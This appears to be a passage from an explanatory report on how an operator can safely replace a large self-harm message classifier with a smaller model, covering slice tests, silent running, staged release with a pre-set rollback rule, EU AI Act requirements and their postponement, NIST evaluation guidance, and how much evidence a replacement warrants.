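Over all 2,700 messages, the new model loses only half a point of recall and would easily pass a test with a 2-point margin. But it fails on slang, so the operator shouldn't release it yet. Suppose the operator adds slang to the training data and tests the new version on another 250 slang messages. The old model catches 14 that the new version misses, and the new version catches 12 that the old model misses. The upper limit on the recall loss is 4.2 points, so the new version passes. The operator must also repeat the other three tests, since retraining can change decisions on any slice.

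### Silent running and staged release

The new model next runs silently beside the old one. It reads live messages and records its decisions, but only the old model's decisions trigger the banner. If the large model costs 30 times as much as the small one, this adds about 3% to the bill. Silent running exposes problems that test cases may miss, such as slow responses at busy times, invalid answers or a sudden fall in confidence. If the models disagreed on 1% of ordinary messages in the test and 3% in live use, the test messages probably weren't typical. Silent running can't show how people react to the new model's banners, because nobody sees them.

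In a staged release, the new model takes over for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. The old model keeps running in the background, so reviewers can still check the cases where the two models disagree. With 1% of users, the new model handles about 35 dangerous messages a week, of which one or two state a plan. That is enough to detect a severe failure but not a 2-point drop in recall, so the early stages can't replace the test.

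The operator should write the rule for returning to the old model before the release starts, when nobody is yet invested in its success. For instance, when half of users are on the new model, the operator could switch back if, over two weeks, the stated plans caught only by the old model outnumber those caught only by the new model by at least eight. If the two models were equally good and disagreed as often as in the test, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rule would usually detect a 10-point fall in recall but miss a 2-point fall. The old model also has to remain available, and the operator should confirm that it will if another company runs it.

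### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Three of its articles are directly relevant to the evidence for a high-risk system: Article 9 on risk management, Article 13 on instructions for use, and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness.

| Article | What the developer must do | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and consider effects on under-18s and other vulnerable groups | The metrics, the thresholds and the judgement of what risk is acceptable |
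| 13 | State the accuracy that users can expect and, "when appropriate", the performance for specific groups of people | Which groups to report, and when it is appropriate |
| 15 | Reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", keep performance consistent over the system's life, and declare the accuracy and its metrics | What level is appropriate, and whether to report recall or only overall accuracy |

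The example decision above would fit Article 9 well because the operator set its margins in advance. A developer who reported only an average might also comply if the average was an appropriate metric for the system's purpose.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing a frontier model with a small one could plausibly count as a significant design change.

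Standards may eventually narrow the developer's choices. A system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The draft on accuracy and robustness, which the Serbian standards body lists as *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), closed for comments in January 2026. It sets general requirements for all kinds of AI system, so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many suicidal messages a classifier may miss.

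A self-harm banner on a general chatbot may not count as high-risk, since it doesn't clearly belong to either group. Emergency triage is more likely to count. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that triage systems may qualify as medical devices under the Commission's draft guidelines. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs an independent assessor's approval, as most devices above the lowest risk class do in practice. The EU's existing medical device rules also apply, and the Commission can remove AI Act duties that those rules already cover.

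A medical device developer who reports results by group, as the Act requires, may still miss the group on which the device performs worst. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model for detecting collapsed lungs did worst on patients without a chest drain. A developer could report that model's accuracy by age and sex and never discover the problem, because the Act leaves the choice of groups open.

### Guidance on evaluation

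In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for making benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. A companion report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends a type of statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each test question along with the ability of each AI system. NIST tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

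A later draft comes closer to what an operator needs to decide on a replacement. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, published in August, that helps organisations design tests for their own purposes instead of relying on general ones, though the operator still has to choose what to measure.

In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network for AI evaluation, published a best-practice document that explicitly excludes both interpreting results and testing whether people can get past a system's safeguards. An operator could follow all of its guidance, get a precise and reproducible score, and still have to decide how many extra misses are acceptable.

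### How much evidence is enough?

The full procedure would waste money for most classifiers. Suppose a support desk sorts 1,000 emails a day and a small model would misfile 20 more of them than the current model. If each mistake takes an employee one minute to correct, the extra mistakes would take 20 minutes a day. At that rate, employees would need 250 days to spend as much time on corrections as the 83 hours of reading in the self-harm example. A test on a few hundred emails and an easy way to switch back would be enough, especially since employees notice misfiled emails and can correct them.

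For the self-harm classifier, a 2-point fall in recall would mean ten more missed messages a day, or about 3,650 a year, and the operator might never hear about most of them. Avoiding that would justify even several months of work. The EU's legal categories similarly depend on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four risk levels for AI systems and notes that most systems pose little or no risk.

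Waiting for evidence can also do harm, depending on what the small model would replace. The operator who can afford to check only 10% of messages with a frontier model misses about 377 dangerous messages a day that the small model would have caught, or more than 22,000 over a two-month test. This operator should probably start running the small model after a short check for false alarms and obvious failures, keep the frontier model on its random sample, and collect the rest of the evidence while both are running. An operator whose frontier model already reads every message has less reason to hurry, because a delay costs it only money.
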